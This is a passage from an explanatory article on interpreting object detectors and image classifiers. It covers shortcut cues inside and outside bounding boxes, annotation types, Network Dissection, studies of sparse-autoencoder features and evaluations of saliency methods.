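| Grad-CAM | 0.154 | 0.515 | 0.147 |
| D-RISE | 0.163 | 0.085 | 0.047 |
| FSOD | 0.791 | 0.614 | 0.065 |
| BSED (best of three versions) | 0.244 | 0.667 | 0.034 |

The ranking changes with the measure. D-RISE is better than FSOD on deletion and far worse on the other two measures. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad write that the experiments differ too much to support a definitive conclusion, and they list the lack of standard benchmarks as an open problem.

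The review's figures also call for some caution. Petsiuk and colleagues measured an insertion score of 0.56 for D-RISE on COCO with YOLOv3, more than six times the figure in the review. The review also lists the same scores for the CRP method on COCO and PASCAL VOC for all three measures, which is probably a copying error.

The share of the heatmap on the object is a poor measure of accuracy for another reason. If a detector uses the lake, an accurate map should be bright there, and this measure would penalise the map for that. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about scores that compare a heatmap with an object's outline.

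Using context isn't always a fault in a detector. A tap is good evidence for a sink, and a detector that uses it may work well in any ordinary kitchen. A project can also check whether context is a problem without a heatmap, by comparing recall on land and near water. *ContextShift* (2026) presents a benchmark that changes an object's surroundings while keeping the object the same. It distinguishes cases where the detector produces fewer candidate boxes from cases where it only becomes less confident. This distinction is useful in practice because lowering the threshold can recover a box with low confidence, but not one that the detector never produced.

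### Shortcuts inside the box

A misleading cue can also lie inside a correct box. Suppose a clinic lays a ruler beside any lesion that worries its doctors, and the ruler's edge often falls inside the annotated boxes for "irregular streaks". The ruler's marks are short, dark lines near the edge of the lesion, so a detector could easily learn them as part of the feature. Its boxes would match the annotators' boxes, even with everything outside the boxes blacked out.

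Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut like this. They put a coloured dot on one corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign in COCO's training images, then trained YOLOv3 on those images. On test images without dots, AP fell by about 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, relative to its usual value. The detector had therefore learned a good deal about the objects themselves, but dots still affected its predictions. A dot on empty background could produce a false hydrant detection, and a dot inside a hydrant's box made the predicted box narrower.

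Test images with dots in the same places would have hidden all of this. However, a dot on the corner is an unusually helpful cue because it shows the detector where the box begins. A ruler at a different angle in each photograph would be less useful for placing the box, though it could still affect the name the detector gives the object.

For webbed feet, the likeliest shortcut inside the box is colour. Mallards have orange feet and crows have black ones, so a detector trained only on these two birds could tell their feet apart without using the webbing. Adding two more birds separates colour from webbing:

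| | Orange or yellow feet | Black feet |
|---|---|---|
| Webbed | Mallard | Canada goose |
| Not webbed | Chicken | Crow |

If the detector uses colour, it will miss the feet of Canada geese and label the feet of chickens "webbed". It might also use texture instead of shape, responding to smooth, wet skin wherever it occurs. Someone could test this by editing a photograph so that a crow's foot keeps its outline but has the skin texture of a mallard's foot. A detector that uses shape should give the edited foot the same label as before.

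The box also contains some background. A spread webbed foot is roughly triangular, and a triangle fills only half of the rectangle around it, so up to half of a perfectly placed box could be water. A masking test that keeps the whole box also keeps this water. Outlining the foot in a few dozen test images would let researchers replace the water without changing the foot.

Boxes still make such shortcuts easier to find. The mallard's foot takes up 0.5% of the photograph, so someone looking for a shortcut inside the box has 3,000 pixels to consider instead of 600,000. Once they suspect a particular cue, they can often annotate it too. Training a detector to box rulers separately from streaks directly penalizes it for confusing the two, and the clinic can measure how often it still does.

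### Features that a rectangle can't record

Dermatologists consider whether a lesion is symmetrical, and birdwatchers compare the length of a bill with the length of the head. A box around the lesion or the head shows where to look, but it doesn't record the answer. Other kinds of annotation can supply part of it:

| Feature | Annotation | What it can recover | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
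| Symmetry | Mask (an outline filled in pixel by pixel) | Whether the two halves have the same shape | Whether they have the same structures inside |
| Overall colour | Mask | The average colour and how much it varies | The colour under neutral light |
| Texture | Mask or whole-image label | Where the texture is, or only that it is present | Which aspect of the texture matters |
| Absence | Whole-image label | That the annotator didn't see the feature | Whether something hid it |
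| Relation between parts | Keypoints (single marked points) | Distances and angles in the image | Depth, and the shape between the points |

Broden, a large collection of annotated images, mixes these types of label. Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled it from existing datasets in *Network Dissection* (2017). Objects, parts and materials mostly have pixel-by-pixel outlines, and every pixel has one of 11 colour names. Scenes and textures have only whole-image labels. Researchers can use a whole-image label such as "striped" to train a classifier, but not to check whether the classifier looked at the stripes.

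A program can measure the symmetry of a lesion's outline by reflecting the mask across a line through its centre and comparing the two versions. Suppose the mask covers 10,000 pixels and shares 8,200 of them with its reflection. Then

IoU = 8,200 / (10,000 + 10,000 − 8,200) ≈ 0.69.

A perfectly symmetrical outline would score 1. The program can try several lines and keep the highest score. But a lesion with a symmetrical outline can be brown on one side and pink on the other, so the program would have to compare colours separately.

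Boxes are a poor way to measure length. A thin bill 50 pixels long fills a box 50 pixels wide when the bird holds it level, but one only about 35 pixels wide when it points down at 45 degrees. Keypoints at the base and tip give 50 pixels in both cases. With a third point at the back of the head, a program can calculate the ratio of bill length to head length, which doesn't depend on how far away the bird is. The ratio is still misleading if the bird faces the camera, because the bill then looks shorter than it is.

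The absence of a feature is harder to locate than its presence. "Foot without webbing" can have a box because the foot is visible, but no one place in a photograph shows that a lesion lacks a blue-white veil. When a detector finds no veil, how likely it is to be right depends partly on its recall. Suppose 20 of 100 lesions have a veil, and the detector marks 18 of them with no false detections. Of the 82 lesions without a box, 2 (about 2.4%) have a veil. That may be accurate enough, but to check a single case a doctor has to inspect the whole lesion.

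Some of these features can still be checked by location. When a program calculates symmetry from a mask or a ratio from keypoints, a person can check whether the outline or the points are in the right place and then repeat the calculation. The person has a score but no location to inspect only when a feature has just a whole-image label, such as "irregular texture".

### Features missing from the list

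A detector finds only the features that experts defined. If they left out something important, the final decision can be poor even when every box is correct. One way to test for this is to train an unrestricted classifier on the same images, using only class labels, and compare its accuracy with that of decisions based on the detected features.

Suppose both systems classify 200 test photographs as waterbirds or landbirds (the numbers are invented):

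| | Unrestricted classifier right | Unrestricted classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decision from features right | 162 | 6 |
| Decision from features wrong | 24 | 8 |

The unrestricted classifier gets 186 right (93%) and the decision from features gets 168 right (84%). If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur only about 0.14% of the time, so the gap of 9 points is unlikely to be chance. But a missing feature is only one possible cause. Replacing one part of the system at a time can narrow it down:

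| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detected features and a simple rule | 84% |
| Annotators' features and the same rule | 89% |
| Annotators' features and a more flexible rule | 90% |
| Unrestricted classifier | 93% |

In this example, detector errors account for 5 of the 9 points and the simple rule for 1. The last 3 points come from information that isn't in the annotators' features, which could be a useful feature that nobody listed, such as neck shape, or a shortcut. On images like those in the Waterbirds training set, an unrestricted classifier could beat a system that uses a complete list of bird features by relying on the background. Comparing the two systems on photographs with equal numbers of each bird on land and water would show how much of the gap depends on the background.

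Even a gap that remains on balanced photographs doesn't identify the missing feature, because many different features could raise accuracy by the same amount. The 24 photographs that only the unrestricted classifier got right are a better source of ideas. An expert might notice that many of them show swimming ducks from behind, with neither the feet nor the bill in view. She could then add a feature visible in those photographs, such as tail shape, have it annotated, and test whether the gap shrinks.

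The comparison can also make an incomplete list look complete, because an unrestricted classifier trained on only 300 images may be too weak to show what is missing. A long list can also match that classifier for the wrong reason, either because information leaks or because the list has so many features, as with the random features in the VLG-CBM tests.

An incomplete list of features can still be the right choice. The seven-point checklist leaves out almost everything a network could measure in a photograph of a lesion, but a doctor can check each item on it. A clinic might reasonably accept a few points less accuracy for that ability to check, provided it has measured the difference.

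### Another network may use something else

Because a webbed-foot detector can't show whether a separate waterbird classifier uses webbed feet, someone has to examine the classifier itself. One way to do so is Network Dissection, which compares a network's channels with annotated regions in four steps:

1. Run the network on all the Broden images, and for each channel find the level of activity that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
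2. In each image, mark the area where the channel exceeds that level.
3. Calculate the IoU between these areas and the annotated areas for each feature, over the whole collection.
4. Name the channel after the feature with the highest IoU, if that is above 0.04.

An IoU of 0.04 is very low. If the two areas are the same size, less than 8% of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of named channels but not the ranking of networks.

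Network Dissection also reports whether people thought the names fitted. For each channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of names that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Channels in early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, and Broden had too few terms for these. An incomplete list therefore limits this method too, because it can't name a feature that nobody annotated.

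Another experiment shows why correct outputs reveal little about what happens inside a network. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them that preserved all the information. If the next layer undoes the mixing, the network gives the same outputs. But the number of different features that matched a channel fell by 80%. Two detectors could likewise produce identical boxes while one has a channel for webbed feet and the other spreads the same information over hundreds of channels.

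A channel can also match a feature without affecting the decision. Dreyer and colleagues switched off channels in object detectors, choosing either the most active channels or those most relevant to the detection. Switching off the most active channels changed the class score less. Their summary measure of this change was 1.49 for the most active channels and 2.43 for the most relevant ones in YOLOv5, and 0.82 and 1.42 in YOLOv6. So a waterbird classifier might have a channel that is active on every webbed foot and still classify images mainly by the lake.

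**Can people predict a network's own features?** In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) took features from the networks themselves instead of from a human list. One channel often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a sparse autoencoder for each network. This second, smaller network rewrites the first one's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set, and each pattern counts as one feature.

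They studied six transformers. For each of 559 photographs, they took the three features that contributed most to the transformer's class prediction, according to a gradient-based estimate, which gave 1,677 trials per transformer. In each trial, a participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, heatmaps of where it was active and an artificial image designed to activate it. The participant then clicked the spot on a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear.

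The score for a click is 100 at the brightest point of the new photograph's heatmap, 50 where the heatmap has its average value and 0 at the dimmest point. It is therefore not the percentage of clicks that were correct. In a second task, participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people:

| Network | Trained on | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
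|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captioned images | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captioned images | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People predicted the features of ViT-B best, although the four newer networks trained without class labels have higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted DINOv2's features worst, as measured by click score, but felt most confident about them. RF-DETR starts from DINOv2 and did well on varied small datasets, so a detector can place its boxes accurately even if it starts from a network whose features people find hard to predict.

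The best predictor of the click score was how local a network's features were, meaning how concentrated their activity was in a small part of the image (rank correlation 0.91). ImageNet accuracy showed no significant relationship with the click score, but with only six networks, the study could have missed any relationship that wasn't very strong.

The "correct" location in this study is itself an estimate, taken from heatmaps made with RISE, the random-masking method that D-RISE extends. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, scores fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S dropped from second to fourth. A bird annotator's box has a firmer basis because other people can check the photograph to see whether the box contains a foot.

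**Using annotated regions to examine another network.** Human annotations can help researchers study a finished network, though a detector's success can't replace that study. *GCPV* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) uses masks of a named feature to find where a network stores it. For each image, a program fits a weighted sum of one layer's channels to the mask. The weights show which channels carry information about the feature in that image. The program then groups the weights from many images to test whether the network represents the feature in one consistent way or several.

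A good match in one image is weak evidence, because a layer with 512 channels and a 14 × 14 grid has 512 adjustable weights for only 196 positions, so some combination could reproduce almost any coarse mask. The method reduces this problem by penalising large weights, but it is stronger evidence if weights from some images also identify the feature in new ones. That would show that the network stores the feature, though the network might still not use it to make its decision.

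To test whether the other network uses a feature, a person can change the annotated region and observe that network's output. Suppose the waterbird classifier gives the mallard photograph a score of 0.97. Covering the foot lowers the score to 0.95, and replacing the lake with a lawn lowers it to 0.40. If covering other patches and replacing the lake with a different lake make little difference, the classifier depends mainly on the lake when scoring this photograph.
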